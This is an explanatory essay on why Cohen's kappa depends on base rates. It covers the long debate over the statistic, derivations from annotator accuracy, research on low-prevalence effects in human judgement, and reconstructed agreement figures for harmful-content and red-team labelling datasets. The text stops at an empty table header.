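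Unlike kappa, the two figures also show which label raters have more trouble agreeing on. For the rheumatologists who knew the order of the X-rays, agreement was 89% on "progression" but 56% on "no progression", the label they seldom used. When they didn't know the order, the figures were 76% and 86%. De Vet and colleagues point out that both measures still depend on how common each label is, though they think this dependence now has a direct clinical meaning.

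That dependence makes positive agreement hard to compare between tasks. A positive agreement of 50% is no better than chance when both annotators flag half of the items, but far better than chance when they each flag 5%.

### Is the dependence a defect?

Researchers accept this arithmetic but have argued for more than 40 years about whether it counts against kappa. Much of the argument took place in psychiatry, where most disorders are rare in the general population. *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996) recounts its early stages. In 1981, Grove and colleagues advised against using kappa when the base rate is 5% or less, which ruled it out for most population samples. In 1985, Spitznagel and Helzer proposed a different coefficient, Yule's Y, so that researchers could compare studies with different base rates. Kraemer, and separately Shrout, Spitzer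 and Fleiss, attacked the proposal two years later. Shrout and colleagues noted that Y also depends on the base rate.

In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (2016; first published 2013), Zhao, Liu and Deng examine 22 agreement measures, list 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities", and call for a new index. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), a growing number of authors have objected to kappa and Krippendorff's alpha since then. A radiology review, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, calls a low kappa at high agreement "a highly contradictory result".

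Whether 95% agreement and a low kappa contradict each other depends on what a reliability figure is supposed to measure. For kappa's critics, it should measure how far raters agree. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, describe what matters as coders' ability to give consistent results. On this view, if two people label 1,000 mostly harmless responses as carefully as 1,000 evenly mixed ones, a figure that is much lower for the mostly harmless set reflects the makeup of that set rather than the raters' reliability.

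The defenders think reliability is the ability to tell items apart. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, says that alpha is zero when observers cannot distinguish among the units they are labelling, or assign labels at random in the overall proportions. Kraemer, and Shrout and colleagues, take a similar view of kappa. If nearly all the items are alike, there is little to tell apart, and a few errors are enough to obscure the real differences.

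De Vet and colleagues explain this with bathroom scales. Suppose a set of scales has a typical error of half a kilogram. Adults differ in weight by tens of kilograms, so the scales rank them almost perfectly. Newborn babies differ far less, so the same scales would rank them poorly. The usual reliability formula divides the variance of the true weights by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true weights have a standard deviation of, for illustration, 15 kg for adults and 0.5 kg for babies, reliability is 0.999 for the adults and 0.50 for the babies, even though the scales have the same typical error for both groups.

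Even De Vet and colleagues, who want clinicians to stop using kappa, accept the distinction between reliability and agreement. They object that people have mistaken kappa, a measure of reliability, for a measure of agreement. Feng and Zhao complain that Krippendorff keeps redefining reliability. They say he once treated it as a synonym for agreement, and in 2016 defined it as the ability to rely on data. That may be a fair complaint about Krippendorff, but it doesn't make the distinction a bad one.

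### Does 80% agreement always mean the same thing?

The critics must also assume that a given level of raw agreement is impressive regardless of the sample. Gwet, for example, says that 80% agreement should yield high reliability. Vach and Gerke (2023) give the best counterexample in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. If two raters each label half of the items positive, 80% agreement is respectable, but if they each label 90% positive, 80% is the lowest agreement possible, and they never label the same item negative. Calling both results equally good ignores how low agreement could have been at those label rates.

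Vach had already defended kappa in a 2005 article, "The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter". Vach and Gerke add that people have exaggerated the problems with kappa, and that these problems arise partly because any reasonable measure has to depend on both the raw agreement and the label rates.

In the 2002 paper, Gwet says that it is not a drawback in itself for reliability to depend on prevalence, but objects to the direction of kappa's dependence. If raters are better at recognising negatives than positives, for instance, their reliability should rise when positives become rare, because more of the items are then negative. If they are good at recognising both, their reliability should be high even when nearly all items are positive or nearly all are negative. Kappa instead falls towards zero in both cases.

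This demand is coherent, but it is for a measure of how often raters label the given items correctly. It doesn't address Vach and Gerke's point, because two raters can be right about nearly all the negatives and still never label the same item positive.

Raw agreement itself changes with the mix of items. Langenbucher and colleagues compared two editions of the American psychiatric manual, DSM-III and DSM-IV, on 370 substance users. For amphetamine dependence, the two editions agreed on 88% of the whole sample, but on only 64% of the people who met at least one DSM-IV criterion for dependence on the drug. Removing the people without symptoms had removed many of the easy agreements. Kappa was low in both groups, at 0.18 and 0.11.

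### What do skewed labels reveal about chance?

Critics have a better argument against the name "chance agreement", because p_e doesn't measure guessing. Gwet argues that when most labels fall in one category, the estimate of chance agreement should be lower, because this suggests that the raters know what they are looking at.

Feng and Zhao report that in an experiment and a simulation, the chance agreement alpha assumes fell as the coding task became harder. One would expect it to rise, since people guess more when a task is hard. Feng and Zhao conclude that alpha's correction reflects how skewed the labels are, not how much raters guessed. The 2022 experiment in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* starts from the same objection, that the popular coefficients assume raters deliberately rate at random, when real raters guess reluctantly.

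Some defenders simply concede this. Kraemer and colleagues dismissed the idea of chance-corrected agreement as a historical curiosity, according to Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*. Erdmann and colleagues themselves call chance measurements a "nonexistent hypothetical concept" and find it hard to imagine why people labelling blindly would happen to reproduce their usual label rates. They recommend reading kappa without any reference to chance, as

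κ = 1 − (variation between labels of the same item) / (variation between labels overall)

Kappa compares how often two labels for the same response differ with how often two labels drawn at random from the whole set differ. For the 1,000 responses with a label rate of 3%, these figures are 5.0% and 5.8%. Labels for the same response therefore differ only slightly less often than random ones, and kappa is 1 − 5.0/5.8 = 0.14. With an even split, the figures would be 5% and 50%, and kappa would be 0.90.

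This has the same form as the intraclass correlation, the standard reliability measure for quantities such as body weight. Erdmann and colleagues say that much of kappa's paradoxical behaviour makes sense when kappa is read this way. Under this reading, the critics' evidence about guessing is no longer an objection to kappa itself, though it still counts against the many papers that describe kappa as agreement with lucky guesses removed.

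### One patient in a thousand

In a disputed example from Zhao, Liu and Deng, two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one person ill, but not the same person, so they agree on 998 of the 1,000. Kappa is −0.001. Zhao and colleagues consider it absurd that 99.8% agreement should yield a reliability of zero.

Krippendorff replied that zero is exactly right. He argued that a test that never led both doctors to the same sick patient is "totally unreliable", and that nobody should trust a doctor who treats patients based on it. Gwet (2013) quotes him in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, a somewhat angry blog post. Gwet accuses Krippendorff of changing the subject from how much two raters agree to how well an instrument detects a rare disease, a question that needs a different experiment.

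Gwet then reverses the example. Suppose the disease is very common, the test is highly reliable, and each doctor finds only one person in 1,000 healthy, but not the same person. They agree that the other 998 are sick, and kappa is still about zero. Gwet takes this as proof that the low value has little to do with the reliability of the test. But Krippendorff's point still holds when the labels are swapped, because the doctors don't agree on who is healthy, and a broken test that came out positive for everyone would have given even higher agreement.

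A better reply is that the example contains almost no information about positives. Perhaps two people were ill and each doctor found one of them. Each doctor would then have been right about 999 of the 1,000 people but missed half of the sick. Or the test may be worthless. The table is consistent with both possibilities, so it doesn't justify "totally unreliable". If both doctors had picked the same person, kappa would have been 1. De Mast, cited by Erdmann and colleagues, gives a similar example with 100 subjects, in which changing a single label lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66.

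Krippendorff has recognised that the data need enough variation, and in 2011 he proposed a way to check for it before testing reliability. Feng and Zhao respond that the paradox persists even in data that pass his check. They are right that a larger sample doesn't remove it. If each annotator flags 3,000 of 100,000 responses and both flag 500 of the same ones, raw agreement is still 95% and kappa is still 0.14. But with 5,000 disputed responses, the result no longer depends on a single case, and we can be confident that the annotators flag mostly different responses.

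### Two questions with different answers

A clinician with one patient wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis, regardless of how varied the other patients in a study were. For this purpose, de Vet and colleagues recommend positive and negative agreement over both kappa and raw agreement. Similarly, an annotator who has just flagged a response may want to know whether someone else would flag it too. Positive agreement gives that probability, which is 17% in the 3% example.

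Kappa measures how well the labels separate the items in a whole population. De Vet and colleagues give screening as a case where this is the right thing to measure, because the aim is to find the few people with an abnormality in a large group. Filtering ordinary chatbot traffic for harmful responses is a similar task.

Defending kappa as a measure of how well labels separate the items of a population requires a clear description of that population. Without one, Erdmann and colleagues insist, kappa has no meaning. They criticise a study that set out to develop a method for judging bad reactions to drugs in a variety of clinical situations, but tested agreement on 63 cases published in prestigious journals. Published cases are unlikely to resemble the ones doctors usually see, so Erdmann and colleagues consider the reported kappas meaningless for clinical practice.

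They also advise against using kappa when one label is very rare, partly because the estimates become unstable and partly because kappa then depends more on the base rate than on the quality of the labelling. The University of York page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, likewise treats kappa as specific to a population. Even sources that deny kappa is defective therefore don't justify comparing a kappa from ordinary traffic with one from a benchmark full of harmful prompts.

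## Would the same annotators get the same kappa on a task with a different base rate?

The same annotators would usually get a different kappa. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.64 when half the responses are harmful but 0.07 when only 1% are, even though their accuracy is the same in both cases.

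Unlike the comparison at 95% raw agreement, this one lets raw agreement vary between tasks, because it depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. The annotators' accuracy might stay the same. It has two parts: sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful responses that an annotator labels harmful, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly harmless responses that the annotator labels harmless. Both measures require every response to have a correct label, which is easier to accept for whether an attack extracted a password than for whether a joke is offensive.

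### Deriving kappa from accuracy

Gwet worked out the necessary probabilities in 2002, and a formula for kappa follows from them. Let b be the base rate, and give both annotators the same sensitivity and specificity. Each flags a share Se of the harmful responses and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so their label rate is

p = b·Se + (1 − b)(1 − Sp)

If the annotators err independently, both flag a given harmful response with probability Se² and a given harmless one with probability (1 − Sp)². The share of all responses that both flag is therefore

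a = b·Se² + (1 − b)(1 − Sp)²

Annotators with the same label rate but unrelated labels would both flag a share p². Subtracting p² from *a* leaves b(1 − b)(Se + Sp − 1)². For equal label rates, the expression for kappa used to find its ceiling simplifies to (a − p²)/(p(1 − p)), which gives

κ = b(1 − b)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

The quantity Se + Sp − 1 measures how well an annotator separates harmful responses from harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who flags both kinds equally often.

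The table applies the formula to two pairs of annotators. The balanced pair has Se = Sp = 0.9. The cautious pair has Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.98, so these annotators miss more harmful items but rarely flag harmless ones.

| Base rate | Balanced pair: raw agreement | Balanced pair: kappa | Cautious pair: raw agreement | Cautious pair: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 77% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 88% | 0.56 |
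| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 92% | 0.52 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 94% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 96% | 0.18 |

The balanced pair's raw agreement stays the same, but its kappa falls by 90%. The cautious pair's kappa rises to a maximum of 0.56 at a base rate of about 23%, then falls while its raw agreement keeps rising.

The base rate also determines which pair has the higher kappa. The balanced pair does when more than about 24% of responses are harmful, and the cautious pair does when fewer are. A researcher who picked annotators by their kappa on an evenly split benchmark would therefore pick the pair with the lower kappa on ordinary traffic.

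### False alarms and the base rate

Writing J for Se + Sp − 1, the same formula can take this form:

κ = J² / (J² + Se(1 − Se)/(1 − b) + Sp(1 − Sp)/b)

The term with Se(1 − Se) comes from inconsistent labels on harmful responses, and the term with Sp(1 − Sp) from inconsistent labels on harmless ones. As harm becomes rare, the first term hardly changes, but the second grows without limit because b is in its denominator. For annotators with high specificity, the second term is roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the base rate. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, this term rises from about 0.04 at a base rate of 50% to about 2 at a base rate of 1%.

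Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful. Each annotator in the balanced pair flags 90 harmful responses and 990 harmless ones. Both flag the same 81 harmful and 99 harmless responses, for a total of 180 shared flags out of the 1,080 each annotator makes. They would share about 117 if their labels were unrelated. In the cautious pair, each annotator flags 70 harmful and 198 harmless responses, and they share about 53 flags, compared with about 7 if their labels were unrelated.

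If the cautious annotators never flagged a harmless response, their kappa would instead rise as the base rate fell, from 0.54 at 50% to 0.70 at 1%, approaching their sensitivity. Rarity lowers kappa only when there are false alarms, which make up a larger share of the flags when harmful responses are rare.

When nearly every item is harmful, missed harm lowers kappa in the same way. In Gwet's second example, sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.9, and kappa falls from 0.50 at a base rate of 40% to 0.20 at 5% and 0.13 at 95%. Decent annotators can therefore also get a low kappa on a benchmark of carefully collected harmful prompts.

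If the annotators differ in accuracy, changing the base rate also changes kappa's ceiling. Suppose one annotator has a specificity of 0.98 and the other 0.96, and both have a sensitivity of 0.7. At a base rate of 50%, they flag 36% and 37% of responses, and the ceiling is 0.98. At 1%, they flag 2.7% and 4.7%, and the ceiling is 0.72. Their actual kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.13. The ceiling falls because the same difference in specificity creates a much larger relative gap between their label rates when harm is rare than on a balanced benchmark.

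### An experiment with a known right answer

In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, the communication researcher Xinshu Zhao and three colleagues tested how agreement coefficients respond to skew in real labels. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers and could make the task harder by reducing the difference between the two longest bars from eight pixels to one.

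The researchers used 9,950 pairs of judgements to assemble 384 artificial rating sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions covered eight levels of difficulty, four numbers of categories and three levels of skew (an even split, 75 to 25, and 99 to 1).

To measure "true reliability", the researchers subtracted lucky agreement from raw agreement. They reasoned that people guess only between the two longest bars, so two guessers are as likely to agree on the right bar as on the wrong one. They therefore estimated lucky agreement as twice the share of pairs that agreed on a wrong answer. Subtracting it leaves the share of pairs that agreed correctly minus the share that agreed wrongly.

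| Split of items | True reliability, as the researchers defined it | Raw agreement | Mean kappa | Kappa that the accuracy model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The last column is calculated from the measured reliability at each level of difficulty. The calculation converts each reliability into an accuracy and averages the resulting kappas, assuming two labels, equal accuracy on both and independent errors. (Some sessions had up to eight categories, but the extra ones were for short bars, and people chose them in only 2.9% of decisions.) The close match suggests that the formula describes these raters well. It also means that kappa should be expected to fall from 0.37 to 0.04 even if the raters' accuracy stays the same.

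A defender of kappa would reject the definition of true reliability. If each rater is right with probability q on every item, a pair agrees correctly with probability q² and wrongly with probability (1 − q)². The difference is 2q − 1, which is accuracy on another scale. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so skew can change it only by changing the raters' accuracy. Someone who thinks reliability means telling items apart would add that a session with 99 items of one kind and one of the other gives raters almost nothing to tell apart.

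The same definition also favours raw agreement, which was the best predictor of true reliability. It explained 84% of the variation between sessions, compared with 31% for kappa. When accuracy is the same on every item, raw agreement is (1 + r²)/2, where r is the true reliability, so for raters better than chance, raw agreement and true reliability always rank sessions in the same order. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, report that some researchers have cited this experiment and begun to publish raw agreement alone, which is a lot to base on one experiment.

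The experiment found that the raters' accuracy didn't depend on the skew, which doesn't follow from any definition. But the raters didn't know the skew and couldn't have guessed it. The researchers suggest a follow-up with raters who have expectations about how common each answer is.

### Several annotators and severity scales

The same thing happens with more annotators and with ordered scores. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, simulated eight raters who scored 100 items on a nine-point scale. They drew the first rater's scores from one of six distributions, which ranged from scores concentrated at both ends of the scale to scores concentrated near the bottom. They drew the other seven raters' scores from a second distribution centred on the first rater's, which fixed how closely the raters agreed.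 They ran each combination 500 times.

In one condition with close agreement, the other raters usually gave the first rater's score or one next to it, and never differed from it by more than two points. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.43 when the scores were crowded together to 0.94 when they were at both ends of the scale. Krippendorff's alpha and a multi-rater version of Cohen's kappa behaved almost identically. The ranges for different levels of agreement overlapped so much that a value of 0.7 could come from any of five levels. Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores, stayed between 0.87 and 0.92 in the same condition. But when the other raters scored entirely at random, Fleiss' kappa and its relatives stayed at zero more consistently than AC2 did.

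Quarfoot and Levine conclude that kappa and alpha are difficult to trust. However, the simulation is structured like the bathroom-scale example. The distributions' parameters imply that the first rater's scores have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points when they lie at the ends of the scale and 0.9 when they cluster together. The other raters typically differ from the first by one point. That hardly makes it harder to tell the items apart in the first case, but it is about as large as the differences between items in the second. Whether a coefficient should reflect the spread of the items depends on what reliability means, which has long been disputed.

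When Quarfoot and Levine increased the number of points on the scale from four to eleven but kept the raters' deviations the same size, all the coefficients rose. A ten-point harm severity scale can therefore yield a higher value than a five-point one even if the raters' scores are no fewer points apart.

### When annotators find the same items hard

The formula assumes that the two annotators make mistakes independently of each other. Thompson and Walter (1988) stressed in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* how strongly kappa depends on the true base rate, and they also warned that errors may not be independent. The assumption is implausible for safety labels, because both annotators are more likely to wrongly flag a fictional scene of violence or a question about medication doses than a request for a cake recipe.

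Suppose that each annotator in the balanced pair still flags 10% of harmless responses, but that all these false alarms fall on a borderline fifth of them. Each annotator flags a borderline response half the time, independently of the other, and never flags the remaining harmless ones. These are the calculated kappas:

| Base rate | Kappa, independent errors | Kappa, shared borderline items |
|---|---|---|
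| 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Kappa still falls, but much less sharply, even though the annotators are no more accurate than before. At a base rate of 1%, both annotators flag the same 576 of every 10,000 responses, and 495 of those are harmless. Their fairly high kappa mostly reflects a shared idea of what looks suspicious.

*Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, a study of 61 people diagnosing worn teeth, found four groups of raters, each with its own shared notion of the condition, and 30 raters who belonged to no group. Two raters from the same group would agree more often than their accuracy alone implies. Two automated judges built on the same language model probably would too.

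Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, extended this idea with a model that divides items into clear ones, which a rater always labels the same way, and inconclusive ones, which the rater labels at random. If the rater labels inconclusive items positive at the same rate as clear ones, kappa equals the share of items that are clear. If that share is also the same among harmful and harmless responses, kappa doesn't depend on the base rate.

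Guggenmoos-Holzmann mainly considered one rater labelling the same items twice. The guessing assumption can also fail. For example, when a pathologist examined 70 prostate samples three times each, kappa was 0.79, but a model that let the guessing rate vary gave a rough estimate of 0.65 for the share of clear samples (standard error 0.20). Still, the model shows that kappa does not have to collapse at low base rates. Whether it does depends on how annotators treat the items they are unsure about, particularly whether they call fewer of them harmful when harm is rare.

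### People miss more when targets are rare

Psychologists have studied that last question for two decades, mostly with images. In a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* found that people missed rare threatening objects just as they missed rare harmless ones.

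Most of the change is in the searchers' threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required far more evidence before reporting one, a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably, with a difference of 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). The threshold shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

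Annotators may miss harmful responses because their attention wanders, as well as because they apply a stricter threshold. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This matters for kappa because two bored annotators will seldom lose attention on the same response, so their misses would add disagreement about harmful responses without reducing false alarms.

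### Concepts that widen when examples become rare

Other experiments found the opposite shift. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to classify items one after another and gradually made one category rarer. People began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare, and to call neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the shift and paid them to resist it.

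In one task, which closely resembles safety labelling, participants played members of a research ethics board and reviewed proposals ranging from highly ethical to highly unethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject innocuous ones, as Gilbert explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (2018).

*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar but weaker effect with short texts. In the study, 138 students decided whether each of 240 statements about a person described part of a mental illness. The share of statements describing clear illness stayed at a third for one group and fell from a third to about 4% for the other, and the second group became more willing to see illness in the statements that remained. The interaction between group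 and time had an odds ratio of 1.66 (p = 0.02), but the study had only 65% power to detect it, so the support is modest. According to Caruso and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues also reproduced the widening. A direct replication of the 2018 paper is still only a proposal on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page.

Feedback helps explain why people sometimes report fewer positives when positives are rare and sometimes report more. If people learn after each item whether they were right, they discover that positives are rare and become reluctant to report them. Without feedback, they may doubt their idea of the category and widen it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested this with 803 people who labelled skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. With feedback, they missed more melanomas when 20% of the images showed melanoma than when 50% did. Without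 feedback, the effect reversed, but not significantly. Lyu and colleagues studied how people identify cancerous blood cells and found that feedback made both novices and experts stricter at low prevalence, while neither group shifted significantly without it.

Annotators of chatbot output can't get feedback on every response unless somebody has already settled the right answers. Without that feedback, widening or no shift at all would be more likely for short responses that people classify one by one. Finding one dangerous sentence in a long transcript is more like searching baggage, where people tend to miss rare targets. None of these experiments used model outputs, so this is an extrapolation.

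### How a shifting threshold changes kappa

Either shift can change kappa a lot. In the next table, the balanced pair labels at a base rate of 5%, and both annotators' thresholds move while their ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones stays the same. The calculation uses the standard signal-detection model, in which the evidence for harm is normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless responses. It again assumes independent errors.

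| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.25 |
| Stricter | 0.60 | 0.99 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Looser | 0.96 | 0.80 | 69% | 0.15 |

The stricter annotators miss four times as much harm but get a much higher kappa, because they raise few false alarms. The looser annotators get the lowest kappa even though they catch nearly all the harm. A team that used kappa to decide which annotators to trust with rare, serious harm could easily choose the ones who miss more of it.

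If one annotator is an automated judge that reads each response with no record of the earlier ones, rarity can't shift its threshold in this way, and only the human's would move. The two could then apply the label at different rates on a new task even though they applied it at the same rate on the old one.

Changing thresholds may also explain some evidence that seems to contradict the fixed-accuracy curves. *Can mental health diagnoses in administrative data be used for research?* collected 91 kappas from 29 studies that compared recorded psychiatric diagnoses with a reference diagnosis. The kappas ranged from below 0 to 1 and had almost no correlation with how common the diagnosis was (r² = 0.003). The review recommends kappa for comparing data sources with different prevalence.

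The review compared different disorders, however, and could not hold accuracy fixed. Doctors who rarely record a rare diagnosis will also rarely record it wrongly, and if there are few enough false positives, kappa need not fall. Some rare disorders may also be easier to recognise. The result is a good reason not to assume that a low base rate always comes with a low kappa, but it doesn't show what would happen to kappa for one pair of annotators, with one label, if the share of positives changed. To avoid having to guess, Thompson and Walter advised measuring agreement in a population where the label is about as common as it will be in use.

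## What do published figures for harmful-content and red-team labels show?

Published kappas for safety labels differ partly because some labels are rarer and partly because some are harder for annotators to apply. Few papers give enough figures to tell how much each factor contributes. In the cases below where the counts can be reconstructed, very low kappas on rare labels reflect real disagreement about which items deserve the label, even when raw agreement is 98% or 99%.

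Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had reviewers judge whether attacks on a language model had succeeded. *SalamahBench* reports agreement on both prompts and model responses.

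### Recovering label rates that papers leave out

Many papers publish kappa and raw agreement but not the label rates. Readers can often work these out, because rearranging kappa's definition gives

1 − p_e = (1 − p_o) / (1 − κ)

When there are two labels and both annotators use each label at the same rate, this expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), and the smaller solution for p is the rate of the rarer label. The equation doesn't show which label is rarer, so that has to come from elsewhere in the paper.

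For the *SalamahBench* prompts, the label rates implied by raw agreement and kappa can be checked against published counts. Raw agreement of 94.4% and a kappa of 0.820 imply an expected chance disagreement of 0.056/0.18 = 0.311, which corresponds to label rates of 19% and 81%. The published counts give an average rate of 80.8% for "harmful".

The table uses this method where a paper gives both figures. The shares in the fifth column are calculated, except those for hateful and violent tweets, which come from published counts. A dash means the paper doesn't give that figure alongside its kappa.

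| Task and study | Annotators | Kappa | Raw agreement | Share of the rarer label | Can readers reconstruct the counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (*SalamahBench*) | 2 | 0.82 | 94.4% | 19% (harmless) | Yes |
| Unsafe responses (*SalamahBench*) | 2 | 0.71 | 85.8% | about 45% (unsafe) | Approximately |
| Refusals (*SalamahBench*) | 2 | 0.67 | 90.8% | about 17% (refusal) | Approximately |
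| Variety of Arabic, six labels (*SalamahBench*) | 2 | 0.42 | 98.1% | about 1.6% (all dialects) | In part |
| Scam tweets (Tonneau and colleagues) | 3 | 0.25 | 99.2% (calculated) | 0.47% (scam) | Yes |
| Adult tweets (Tonneau and colleagues) | 3 | 0.71 | 99.0% (calculated) | 1.7% (adult) | Yes |
| Hateful, offensive or neutral tweets (Tonneau and colleagues) | 3 | 0.50 | – | about 0.3% (hateful) | No |
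| Violent or non-violent hate (Tonneau and colleagues) | 2 | 0.65 | – | about 8% (violent) | No |
| Successful attacks (Ganguli and colleagues) | 3 and the attacker | 0.49 | – | – | No |
| Undesirable behaviour (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 2 per item | 0.76 | 88.9% | about 36% | Approximately |
| Harmful counselling replies (*MHSafeEval*) | AI judge and experts | 0.33–0.39 | 77.9–86.8% | roughly 11–24% | Approximately |

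The table gives Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters and Fleiss' kappa for larger groups. The rarer label's share ranges from under 0.5% to about 45%, so these kappas fall on very different parts of the curves derived earlier. The row with the highest raw agreement, 99.2%, has the lowest kappa.

### 500 prompts, 28 disputes

Two native Arabic-speaking safety experts independently judged 500 prompts for *SalamahBench*. They agreed that 390 were harmful and disagreed on 28, which leaves 82 that both called harmless. The paper doesn't report which expert called each of the 28 harmful, but kappa rounds to 0.820 whether the disagreements split evenly or all go the same way.

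Agreement was high on both labels. It was 96.5% on "harmful" and 85.4% on "harmless", the label the experts used less.

If the experts had instead labelled 500 prompts from ordinary traffic, each flagged 25 (5%) as harmful, and again disagreed on 28, they would have flagged only 11 prompts in common. Kappa would then be 0.41.

Because agreement on 500 prompts was 94.4%, *SalamahBench* used a single annotator for each of the remaining 10,254, which nearly halved the work. This was reasonable because 82 of the 500 prompts were harmless and the annotators disagreed about few of those. On ordinary traffic, the same 94.4% would have been a poor reason to rely on one annotator, because two annotators would have disagreed about more than half of the flags.

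The researchers also had two experts label the same 1,440 model responses on two questions that differed only in what they asked: whether the response was unsafe, and whether it was a refusal. The experts agreed more often about refusals (90.8%) than about safety (85.8%), but kappa was lower for refusals (0.67) than for safety (0.71).

The implied label rates explain the reversal. The experts called nearly half the responses unsafe but only about a sixth refusals. (The equation also allows a refusal rate of five-sixths, but the final labels mark 42% of the responses as unsafe, and a refusal is unlikely to be unsafe.) These rates imply agreement of about 84% on "unsafe" and 72% on "refusal". Agreement on the rarer label is therefore higher for the "unsafe" task, as kappa is.

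### Scams and adult content on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues report that raw agreement exceeded 97% for both scams and adult content, but Fleiss' kappa, averaged over eight languages, was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. They attribute the low kappa for scams to scams being rare and harder to label consistently.

Their tables make it possible to estimate how much each contributes. To check another result, they counted how many of 80,000 randomly sampled tweets at least one, at least two or all three annotators had flagged. Subtraction gives the number of tweets with exactly one, two or three flags:

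| | Scam | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with exactly one flag | 807 | 769 |
| Tweets with exactly two flags | 114 | 471 |
| Tweets with three flags | 34 | 797 |
| Average label rate | 0.47% | 1.71% |
| Raw agreement between two annotators | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Positive agreement | 19% | 70% |
| Fleiss' kappa, all languages together | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The values below the third row are calculated. The kappas differ slightly from the published ones because they are calculated from pooled tweets instead of averaged over languages, and because the published ones also cover tweets that the researchers sampled for their popularity.

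Annotators agreed slightly more often about scams than about adult content, but when one annotator called a tweet a scam, a second did so only 19% of the time. The low kappa therefore reflects real disagreement, because annotators mostly flagged different tweets as scams.

Having three annotators also allows an estimate of their accuracy. Let f be the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. If all annotators are equally accurate and err independently, then for scams

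b·Se + (1 − b)·f = 0.474%, the average label rate

b·Se² + (1 − b)·f² = 0.090%, the chance that two given annotators both flag a tweet

b·Se³ + (1 − b)·f³ = 0.0425%, the chance that all three do

These are three equations with three unknowns. Solving them for each label gives:

| | Scam | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.39% | 1.71% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.29% | 0.29% |

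The false-alarm rates for scams and adult content are the same, but scams are about a quarter as common, and annotators miss half of them.

If annotators spotted scams as well as they spot adult content, but scams stayed as rare as they are, kappa for scams would rise from 0.19 to 0.44. If scams were as common as adult content but as hard to spot as they are now, it would rise to 0.35. Rarity therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the gap between scams (0.19) and adult content (0.69), depending on which we change first, and difficulty accounts for the rest.

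This estimate is rough because it treats the annotators for eight languages as interchangeable, although Turkish alone supplied 43% of the tweets that most annotators called adult content. Annotators also probably share some mistakes, which the model would count as correct flags.

A comparison within countries supports the conclusion without needing the model. For four mainly English-speaking countries, Tonneau and colleagues had the same three annotators per country label both kinds of content. In three of these, scams were about as common as adult content, or more so. The counts below are tweets that a majority flagged, out of roughly 10,000 random tweets per country:

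| Country | Scam tweets | Kappa, scam | Adult tweets | Kappa, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
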